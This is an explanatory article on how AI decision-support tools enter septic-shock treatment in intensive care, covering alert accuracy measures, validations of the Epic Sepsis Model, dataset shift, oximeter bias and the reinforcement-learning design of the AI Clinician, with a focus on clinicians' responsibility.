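# Clinicians' responsibility for AI-informed treatment decisions, and the technical understanding it requires

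## How AI tools enter treatment decisions in intensive care

A decision support tool is software that gives a clinician a prediction, alert or recommendation about a patient. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades. Since the 2010s, developers have increasingly built these tools with machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from past patient records instead of following one written by experts. When a clinician acts on a tool's output and the patient is harmed, the clinician usually has to answer for the treatment, even though other people designed, bought and set up the tool. Ethicists, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether that is fair, and about how well a clinician must understand the tool's workings to carry the responsibility.

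### Intensive care and septic shock

Intensive care is the treatment of people whose organs are failing or may soon fail. The *White Paper on Early Critical Care Services in Low Resource Settings* adopts a definition from the field's world federation, in which the main goal is to keep the body from deteriorating further while clinicians treat the underlying disease. A ventilator may breathe for the patient, and a dialysis machine may do the work of the kidneys. Monitors record heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen continuously, and laboratory results, scans and written notes add more data. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* that this volume of data, together with rapid changes in the patient and severe time pressure, makes the intensive care unit both an ideal and a difficult place to test AI tools.

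Many intensive care patients cannot speak for themselves because they are sedated, delirious or have a breathing tube in the windpipe. A relative may be able to say what the patient would have wanted, but in the first minutes of an emergency there is often nobody to ask. These patients also cannot point out errors in the record the software relies on, as someone in an outpatient clinic might.

Developers have built many of the best-known tools for sepsis. In the international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) define sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection, and estimate that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Septic shock is sepsis in which the circulation is also failing, which raises the risk of death.

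Doctors treat the failing circulation in two main ways. Intravenous fluids, usually salt solutions, refill the blood vessels so that the heart has more to pump, but fluid can leak into the lungs if too much is given. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels, and norepinephrine is the usual first choice. These drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm, and can kill surrounding tissue if they leak from a small vein.

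How much fluid to give before starting a vasopressor is an open question. Prescott and colleagues' panel suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as low for the fluid volume and very low for the sequence. "Suggest" marks a conditional recommendation, which suits most patients but which a clinician may reasonably set aside for a particular patient. This makes it a poor basis for rigid performance targets. After the first 30 millilitres per kilogram, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), an online list of the same recommendations, accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to fluid.

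The panel listed five trials of vasopressor timing as under way, and one has since published results. That trial enrolled patients in emergency departments and compared restricted fluid plus an early vasopressor with more fluid plus a later vasopressor over the first 24 hours. *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, an account of the trial by the New Zealand research institute MRINZ, reports that survival at 90 days was similar in the two groups. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6 percent of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0 percent of the other group. These are averages over everyone enrolled, and some patients may still do better with one approach than the other. A tool that adjusts treatment to the individual is meant to find those patients.

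In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman who weighs 70 kilograms has pneumonia and septic shock. She is sedated and on a ventilator, and her husband has not yet reached the hospital. She has received one litre of fluid. Her mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) is 56 millimetres of mercury, and the usual target is 65. The doctor would give roughly another litre, which would bring her to the guideline's 30 millilitres per kilogram, and would start norepinephrine only if her pressure stayed low. An AI tool on the unit's computer recommends norepinephrine now and much less fluid. The doctor has a few minutes to decide, and the evidence does not let him dismiss the recommendation as plainly wrong or cite a settled rule for following it.

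### Four kinds of tool

In intensive care, "AI" covers software that does quite different jobs. For someone who has to act on the results, the most useful way to sort this software is by its inputs and outputs.

| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score with fixed weights | A short list of vital signs or laboratory values | A point total, or a risk calculated from it | NEWS, APACHE, SAPS |
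| Machine-learned risk alert | Many items from the electronic record, updated as they arrive | A probability, and a notice to staff when it passes a set level | TREWS, Epic Sepsis Model |
| Treatment recommender | The patient's current state and recent treatment | A proposed action, such as a drug dose | AI Clinician |
| Large language model | Text, such as notes or a typed question | Text, such as a summary, a draft letter or a suggested diagnosis | Chart-summary and note-drafting software |

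A nurse can work out the first kind of score by hand. NEWS, the National Early Warning Score, adds up points for abnormal vital signs. APACHE and SAPS, which predate the current wave of machine learning, use weights estimated from patient data. These weights need recalibrating from time to time as the patient population changes. Even a simple score needs some explanation. Prescott and colleagues recommend NEWS and several similar scores for sepsis screening, but add that "bedside clinicians need to understand the limitations of each tool."

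A risk alert uses a prediction model to estimate the probability of an outcome such as sepsis or death, and notifies staff when that probability reaches the alert threshold. Alerts do not require machine learning. In a randomised trial of 60,055 patients that Prescott and colleagues cite, hospitals introduced an electronic alert based on qSOFA, a short fixed score, along with staff education and feedback. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15 percent in relative terms. Because the hospitals introduced all three measures together, the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the alert. Prescott and colleagues make no recommendation on AI for sepsis screening, and leave the question to future comparative studies.

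The tool in the septic-shock case is a treatment recommender. Its best-known real counterpart is the AI Clinician, which suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor. Its developers used reinforcement learning, a method that learns which sequence of actions leads to the best long-term outcome. Hadweh and colleagues note that the evidence for it is retrospective and that prospective trials have yet to confirm it. After an alert such as "high risk of death", the doctor still has to work out what to do, whereas a recommender's output is already a plan, which the doctor has to compare with their own.

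Large language models are systems trained to produce text. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues, 2026) describes them as complementary tools for documentation, drawing information together and communication. They are harder to classify than the other three kinds of tool because the user's question determines the output. The same model can summarise three weeks of notes and, minutes later, propose a norepinephrine dose if someone asks for one. The paper also warns that its categories of AI often overlap in practice.

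All the machine-learned tools depend on training. For a risk alert, developers gather the records of past patients and label each one with the outcome, such as whether the patient developed sepsis. A program starts with a formula whose weights are more or less arbitrary. It applies the formula to a record, compares the resulting probability with the label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over thousands of records until the error stops shrinking. The developers then test the finished formula on records they kept out of the training, before a hospital runs it on new patients. Training a recommender also requires data on the treatments that past patients received. Training a language model starts with predicting the next word in a very large body of text.

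The finished formula therefore reflects which measurements tended to come before which outcomes in the hospitals that supplied the records, under the care those hospitals gave. Hadweh and colleagues point out that predictions may be skewed for groups of patients who are under-represented in the data. Errors in the labels also carry over into the formula, and sepsis is hard to label. Prescott and colleagues estimate that about 10 to 30 percent of patients whom doctors first treat for sepsis turn out to have a non-infectious or non-bacterial condition. A developer who counted every treated patient as a case of sepsis would therefore train the model on incorrect labels.

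### What doctors report using

Treatment recommenders raise the sharpest questions about responsibility, but they make up little of the AI that doctors now use. The best recent figures for the United States come from the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* by the American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation. It covered 1,692 physicians across specialties between January 15 and February 2, 2026, of whom 1,342 answered the question "Which, if any, of these AI use cases do you currently incorporate into your ..." They could choose from a list of 17 uses, or answer that they used none or were unsure what their practice offered. Of those who answered, 72 percent chose at least one use, 19 percent reported none and 9 percent were unsure.

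Those answers produced two headline figures. The American Medical Association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), puts the share of physicians who use AI in their practices at 81 percent. That figure adds the 9 percent who were unsure to the 72 percent who named a use, and a chart in the full report labels it more precisely as "any awareness or use". Trade coverage such as TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* (2026) gives 72 percent, which is the better figure for how many doctors say they use AI.

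The choice of figure also affects the trend. The 2023 questionnaire, in which 38 percent named a use, had no "unsure" option, so the comparable figure for 2026 is 72 percent. By that comparison, reported use nearly doubled, whereas the press release states that it more than doubled. The comparison is still inexact because the list of uses has grown and the 2026 results include partly completed questionnaires. All the answers are self-reported, and nobody checked them against what the practices had installed.

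The most common use of AI among the doctors surveyed was summarising medical research and standards of care (39 percent), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30 percent), documenting visits and billing codes (28 percent) and summarising charts (28 percent). Assistive diagnosis was at 17 percent, and choosing a treatment is not among the seven uses for which the report gives current figures. The survey does not report intensive care separately. Still, a summary can affect treatment without recommending any. If a language model leaves a history of heart failure out of a chart summary, the doctor who reads it may be too confident in giving the next litre of fluid.

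### Who controls what

By the time the recommendation in the septic-shock case reaches the doctor, other people have already made most of the choices behind it.

The developer chose the training records and the target outcome, such as survival to discharge or survival at 90 days. The developer also chose how much of the tool's reasoning to display, and decides when to retrain it. The hospital chose to buy the tool and install it in this unit. It typically decides who receives an alert, and sometimes sets the alert threshold. It is also in the best position to check afterwards whether the tool works on its own patients. The hospital controls the data feed too, and Hadweh and colleagues report that many hospitals lack robust systems for passing high-frequency monitoring data to such software. If a blood pressure reading reaches the tool twenty minutes late, the recommendation is based on the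 patient's earlier condition, which may have changed.

A regulator decides whether the developer may sell the tool, for what stated purpose and on what conditions, but does not take part in the decision about this woman. De Lazzaro and colleagues explain that a tool's risk class under the European Union's AI Act depends on its intended purpose, autonomy and potential impact, and that many decision support tools in intensive care count as high risk.

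That leaves clinicians with the last step. They can examine the patient, weigh the recommendation against what they find, and order the drug or fluid, but they usually cannot inspect the training data or change the software. Many doctors want to be involved in the earlier steps. In the American Medical Association's survey, 55 percent wanted to be consulted about adopting AI in their practice, and another 30 percent wanted to be responsible for it.

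If the patient is harmed, responsibility may be moral, legal or professional. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit for what happened, given what one knew and could control. Legal liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. Professional accountability is a clinician's obligation to justify their conduct to an employer or a licensing body, which may restrict the right to practise.

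An AI tool cannot bear responsibility for a treatment decision. De Lazzaro and colleagues describe AI as decision support without legal autonomy, and ask whether the clinician, the developer or the institution should answer for an algorithm's error. American doctors evidently want that question settled. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it, clear liability frameworks had the best average rank, and 31 percent of respondents ranked them first.

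Deciding whether a doctor is responsible in one sense does not settle whether he is responsible in other senses. Suppose he starts norepinephrine because an AI tool recommended it, without examining the patient, and she recovers. He owes her no compensation, but his colleagues may think he acted badly, and his licensing body could still ask him to explain his decision.

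## What a predicted risk does and does not say about a patient

The doctor in the septic-shock case already knows that his patient has sepsis. This may have been far from obvious a few hours earlier in the emergency department, and developers build risk alerts for that earlier stage. Alerts are also easier to check than recommended doses, because researchers can compare each alert with what happened to the patient afterwards. Researchers who have done this found that a tool can rank patients well by risk even when most of its alerts are wrong.

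### Counting right and wrong alerts

A true alert flags a patient who has the condition, and a false alert flags one who does not. A missed case is a patient with the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged. Everyone else is correctly unflagged. Three measures follow from these counts:

Sensitivity = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + missed cases)

Specificity = correctly unflagged patients ÷ (correctly unflagged patients + false alerts)

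Positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

Sensitivity is measured among patients who have the condition, and specificity among those who do not. A clinician who has just received an alert does not know which group the patient belongs to, so the positive predictive value is more useful at that point.

Suppose a tool with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 7 percent have sepsis. It flags 56 of the 70 patients with sepsis and 93 of the 930 without it, so only about 38 percent of its alerts are correct. If the same tool is used in a hospital where 2 percent of patients have sepsis, that figure drops to about 14 percent.

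| | 7 percent have sepsis | 2 percent have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| True alerts | 56 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 14 | 4 |
| Patients without sepsis | 930 | 980 |
| False alerts | 93 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 56 ÷ 149 = 38% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |

The tool is equally sensitive and specific in both hospitals. It flags 80 percent of patients with sepsis and 10 percent of those without, but so many patients don't have sepsis that false alerts outnumber true ones. An alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by eight, the ratio of those two percentages. If the odds were low before the alert, they may still be low after it.

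The absence of an alert also needs careful interpretation. In the first hospital, 14 of the 851 unflagged patients have sepsis, so the tool is right for about 98 percent of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a tool that never alerted would be right for about 93 percent of all the hospital's patients.

### Moving the alert threshold

A lower alert threshold catches more cases and produces more false alerts.

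Raising the threshold for a sepsis alert reduces false alerts but misses more cases. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert built into Epic Systems' electronic record software, on 198,494 hospital visits, 5,832 of which involved sepsis. With the threshold at 9 on a scale of 0 to 100, the model caught 82 percent of the sepsis cases, and 11 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. This means roughly 1,000 missed cases and 37,000 false alerts. At a higher threshold, the model caught 60 percent of cases, and 20 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, which means about 2,300 missed cases and 14,000 false alerts.

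Between those two settings, the hospital avoids about 18 false alerts for every extra case it misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many staff are free to check patients, how much harm a late diagnosis does and what happens after a false alert. A false alert does little harm if a nurse only takes a quick look at the patient, but it can do more if the patient is given unnecessary antibiotics. Staff who get too many false alerts also start to ignore the true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

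### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Because sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, researchers often report a measure that covers every threshold. They plot sensitivity at each threshold against the share of patients without the condition whom the tool flags, and measure the area under the resulting receiver operating characteristic curve. For a tool that predicts sepsis, this area is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an area of 1 means that every patient with sepsis scores higher than every patient without it.

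A high area under the curve does not guarantee useful alerts. Dutta and colleagues used several definitions of sepsis, including Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and SEP-1, which underlies hospital quality reporting in the United States. The area under the curve was higher for SEP-1 (0.94 against 0.89), but the predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was lower (6.8 percent against 11.4 percent). SEP-1 identified fewer than half as many cases in the same visits, so true alerts were rarer. For this reason, the review *Transforming sepsis management* recommends reporting sensitivity and predictive value at the thresholds hospitals would use, alongside the area under the curve.

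Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 patients to whom it assigns a 30 percent risk go on to have the outcome. A model can rank patients well without being calibrated. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would not change the order of the patients or the area under the ROC curve, but the predicted risks would then be about half the observed frequencies.

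Poor calibration matters when a clinician reads the score as a probability, which is easy to do when the scale runs from 0 to 100. Epic described the output of its first version as "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from the second version does not mean a 60 percent risk. In their data, the predictive value never passed 50 percent, even at thresholds that very few patients reached.

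### The Epic Sepsis Model from 2021 to 2026

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on patients whose data Epic had not used to build it. The study looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays.

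The model's area under the curve was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 18 percent of stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12 percent, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Patients without an alert still had a risk of about 5 percent, not far below the average. Doctors were already treating most of the cases the model caught. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 were flagged and had not received timely antibiotics.

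Part of the gap between the two sets of results came from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's developers counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he objected that billing codes are imprecise and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, so a model trained to predict when they recognise it will not necessarily help them recognise it sooner.

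In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested that concern on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the first version's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
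| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the last row is no better than chance. To see how this can happen, suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score rises a few minutes later and sets off an alert. At five o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The alert came almost three hours before that, but the doctor learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. In Kamran and colleagues' data, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria in 85 percent of sepsis cases.

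Leakage may not account for the whole drop, since a model also has less data early in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though less than the Epic model's did. The first version of the Epic model also performed poorly at other hospitals. In two county emergency departments in 2023, its sensitivity within a six-hour window was 14.7 percent (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

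Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 visits in four American health systems, each of which had trained the new version on its own patients. The new version performed better in all four, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was 13 to 26 percent, so most of its alerts were still false.

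It also did much better before clinicians had acted. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (lactate builds up in the blood when the circulation is failing), the area under the curve was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients the model correctly flagged, the typical alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system.

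Dutta and colleagues ran the new version without showing clinicians its scores, so the scores could not influence care. They conclude that its performance did not drop significantly before treatment. That holds for blood cultures and antibiotics, but for Sepsis-3 the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. This drop is a serious qualification because lactate was the first relevant order in nearly half of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied. The new version can often warn staff before they have acted, but some of its accuracy probably still depends on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

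The figures for advance warning also leave out the patients the model missed. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis during that period. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If the model caught 60 percent of the remaining cases, it caught about 42 percent of all cases.

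A model's measured accuracy can depend on how its predictions are counted, even for the same patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested the second version without local training on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. The common method, which takes each patient's highest score, gave an area under the curve of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, lowered the area under the curve to 0.62 and raised the number of false alerts to 24 for every true one.

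The common method makes the model look better than it is, partly because patients without sepsis tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alert. The hour-by-hour method is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift, but its results depend on the time window the researchers choose.

Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first to reduce the burden. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and their simulation of an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause, the area under the curve fell to 0.53. The pause after a false alert can suppress a later true one, so a hospital that mutes alerts should also check how many cases it now misses.

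The most relevant result for intensive care comes from Dutta and colleagues, who compared predictions of sepsis within eight hours across hospital units. The area under the curve was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal vital signs, which makes patients who are developing sepsis harder to pick out.

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first, according to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues. A clinician who has read that "the Epic model" is good or bad therefore needs to know which version the hospital runs. Establishing whether the alerts help patients requires studies of outcomes, not just these studies of accuracy.

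### Why accuracy changes between hospitals and over time

Wong and colleagues compared four health systems in 2026 and found that the score needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Such variation is often caused by dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives.

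Some of the difference comes from differences between patients. The model did worst at two university referral centres, which treat many complicated cases, and better in the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, 72 percent of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 percent at the University of Michigan. Sepsis is harder to predict when it develops in someone already in hospital for another serious illness. A hospital that opens a transplant unit may therefore get less accurate alerts from the same software.

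Hospitals also measure different things at different times. The problem with early blood counts affected 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10 percent at Emory, partly because hospitals vary in how quickly they can draw and process blood. Missing data can also make a patient look healthier than they are. Dutta and colleagues' system assumed a patient was breathing room air if the record did not state how much oxygen they were receiving. If a patient needs a high flow of oxygen to keep a normal blood oxygen level, and a nurse has not yet entered the flow, the patient's lungs look healthy in the data.

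A doctor's decision to order a test can be informative, whatever the result. In a hospital where doctors order a lactate test only when they are worried, the order is a warning sign, and a model trained there can learn to treat it as one. If the hospital then starts testing lactate in every emergency patient, the order no longer indicates that a doctor is worried, and the model may immediately start to overestimate the risk of thousands of fairly healthy people.

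The difficulty of labelling sepsis also affects the accuracy figures. Among the same 198,494 visits, Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a public health definition and 2,366 under SEP-1. The automated version of Sepsis-3 counts only patients for whom staff ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If doctors overlook a case and never treat it, the patient is recorded as not having sepsis, and a model that correctly flags the patient is marked wrong.

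Labels can be wrong about timing too. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Dutta and colleagues' typical alert came 3.4 hours before that point, so an alert that counts as early under the label may come after a doctor would have started treatment. The seven-hour figure is approximate, because the survey used only eight cases and clinicians may spot sepsis more readily in a written case than on a busy ward.

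An alert can help create the label it is judged against. If it prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 study. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. But all four systems had already been using the old version's alerts, so the earlier rates may have included the same effect.

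A software update can abruptly change what a score means. Michigan used a threshold of 6 for the first version. In Dutta and colleagues' hospitals, the second version would have flagged 21 percent of visits at a threshold of 9, and more at 6. A hospital that installed the update and kept its old threshold could be flooded with alerts. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in accuracy over five and a half months while the model stayed the same. That is reassuring about slow drift over a short period, but it does not show how accurate the model will be after the next update.

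### How a biased measurement enters a score

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually on a finger, that estimates the blood's oxygen level by shining light through the skin. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and the device is more likely to read too high in patients with darker skin. Testing a sample of arterial blood is more accurate, but staff do it much less often.

Suppose two patients both have a true oxygen saturation of 91 percent, but the oximeter reads 91 for the patient with lighter skin and 94 for the patient with darker skin. The early warning score NEWS gives three points for the first reading and one for the second. If both patients have four points from their other vital signs, their totals are seven and five. A total of seven triggers an emergency response and a total of five triggers an urgent review, so the patient with darker skin may wait longer although both are equally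 short of oxygen. Both totals are added correctly, so a clinician cannot tell from the total alone that the oximeter reading was wrong.

Machine-learned models can inherit the same error. De Lazzaro and colleagues describe a sepsis model with only six inputs, including oxygen saturation. Such a model cannot account for a reading of 94 being less reliable in one patient than in another. Retraining it on more patients with darker skin would not fully solve the problem, because the new records would contain the same faulty readings.

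The error may also be hard to detect afterwards. Wong and colleagues checked the second Epic version for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that the groups' different sepsis rates largely explained any differences. Such a check compares the scores with the sepsis labels. Sepsis-3 labels depend partly on how well the lungs are working, and some automated versions use the oximeter reading when no arterial sample exists. A falsely high reading could then both lower the score and hide the organ failure that should have counted as sepsis, so the patient would be recorded as correctly unflagged. To find such cases, a hospital would have to compare oximeter readings with arterial samples, and anti-discrimination law may give it another reason to do so. A clinician who knows about the problem can take an arterial sample when a patient looks more breathless than expected from the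 reading.

### What a 30 percent risk means

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives the woman in the septic-shock case a 30 percent risk of dying in hospital. Of every 100 past patients to whom it would have given that figure, about 30 died. That figure does not show whether she will die. The model may also give no indication of how uncertain its estimate is. Kamran and colleagues point out that the first Epic model gave only a single figure, with no range around it.

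Those 100 patients resemble her only in the ways the model accounts for. A second model with different inputs would group her with different patients and might put her risk at 20 percent. Both models could be well calibrated, since each figure would be correct on average for its own group.

The choice of group can make a large difference. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, 14.5 percent of all flagged patients had sepsis, but the figure was 22.9 percent among those under 34 and 13.7 percent among those over 69. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, but the model also flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the younger ones. An alert was therefore more likely to be correct for a young patient, although the figure for the youngest group is uncertain because that group had only 54 cases.

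The doctor may also know things that are missing from the model's inputs. The patient's legs may be cold and mottled, and nobody has entered that in the record. Her husband may say that she had chemotherapy at another hospital last week. Either fact could make her risk higher than 30 percent, and the doctor would be right to take it into account. But if he is worried about her low blood pressure, the model has probably used that already, and raising the estimate would count it twice. He can tell the two situations apart only if he knows the model's inputs.

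The model was trained on data from patients under treatment, so the 30 percent is a forecast for patients who receive similar care. It does not show whether this woman's risk would fall if the doctor started norepinephrine now instead of giving another litre of fluid.

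## How systems recommend treatments, and what they cannot establish

A recommendation to start norepinephrine depends on comparing what would happen to the woman if she received the drug now with what would happen if she received another litre of fluid instead. Only one of these will happen. Each past patient's record likewise shows only what followed the treatment that patient received, not what would have followed the alternative.

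### Risk of death and benefit from treatment

The effect of a treatment on a patient's risk of death is her risk without it minus her risk with it. A prediction model estimates only her risk under usual care, which is neither of these.

Suppose adding a drug to usual care would lower one patient's risk of dying from 60 to 58 percent, and another's from 30 to 15 percent. A good risk alert ranks the first patient higher, even though the second would benefit far more from the drug. A very high risk can even mean that the disease is beyond treatment. The editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* describes this limit of risk prediction and presents reinforcement learning as the kind of algorithm that can overcome it.

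Randomised trials are the standard way to measure a treatment effect. They assign the drug at random, so the two groups are alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. In ordinary hospital records, a doctor chose who got the drug, usually for a good reason, and that reason is often linked to survival independently of the drug.

### Why a helpful treatment can look harmful

Doctors tend to give aggressive treatments to their sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. This distorts comparisons between treated and untreated patients, a problem called confounding by indication. In the following invented example, a hospital has 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill patients, and its doctors treat most of the severely ill patients and few of the mildly ill ones.

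| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All patients | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Treated patients do better in both groups, but in the bottom row the treatment appears to nearly double the death rate, because that row mostly compares severe patients with mild ones. If severity is the only relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, we can use the rates within each group to estimate what would have happened under other choices. By that estimate, 45 of the 200 patients would have died if all had been treated, and 60 if none had.

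The correction works only if the hospital recorded severity. Suppose the doctors also looked at patients' legs, treated those whose skin was cold and mottled, and did not record what they saw. Within the "severe" row, the treated patients would then be sicker than the untreated ones, and the table would understate the treatment's benefit. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistical check can prove that a dataset contains every such factor. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether it does.

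Gottesman and colleagues also trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on confounded data from sepsis records, and it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records held almost no examples of very sick patients who went untreated, so the algorithm rated the untried option above the one with known bad results.

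In another experiment, the algorithm could recommend only when to put a patient on a ventilator. It recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did, because it could identify patients who needed more care but had no other treatment to recommend. The excess disappeared once it could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built a treatment recommender from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. Their goal was a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to every condition a patient might be in.

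The researchers first cut each patient's record into four-hour windows, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and summarised each window with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program then sorted the windows into 750 groups with similar measurements, called "states". For the woman in septic shock, the software would find the state closest to her measurements and treat her the same as everyone else in it, regardless of how she got there. A patient whose blood pressure is falling and one whose pressure is recovering can be assigned to the same state.

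The actions were combinations of a vasopressor dose and a fluid volume, each at one of five levels, which makes 25 possible actions.

| Level | Vasopressor, in micrograms per kilogram per minute | Fluid over four hours, in millilitres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 50 |
| 3 | 0.08 to 0.22 | 50 to 180 |
| 4 | 0.22 to 0.45 | 180 to 530 |
| 5 | More than 0.45 | More than 530 |

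These levels are coarse at the top. The litre of fluid the doctor has in mind falls into level 5, as would three litres.

Next, for each state and action, Komorowski and colleagues counted how often patients moved to each other state in the following window. They dropped transitions seen fewer than five times so that the software would not recommend actions doctors almost never took. They also left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment as futile, since those decisions no longer aimed at survival. They set a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. In the main model, survival meant being alive after 90 days.

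The value of a state is the average reward that patients in it can expect if doctors follow a given policy from that point on:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

- s is the patient's current state, and s′ is a state she might be in four hours later.
- a is an action, one of the 25 dose combinations.
- π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s.
- T(s′|s,a) is the probability that a patient in state s who receives action a moves to state s′.
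- R(s′) is the reward on reaching s′, which is zero until the patient's record ends in survival or death.
- γ is the discount factor. Komorowski and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a reward loses 1 percent of its weight for each step it lies in the future.
- V(s′) is the value of the next state, worked out in the same way. It is zero once the record has ended.
- Σ means adding up, first over the possible next states and then over the possible actions.

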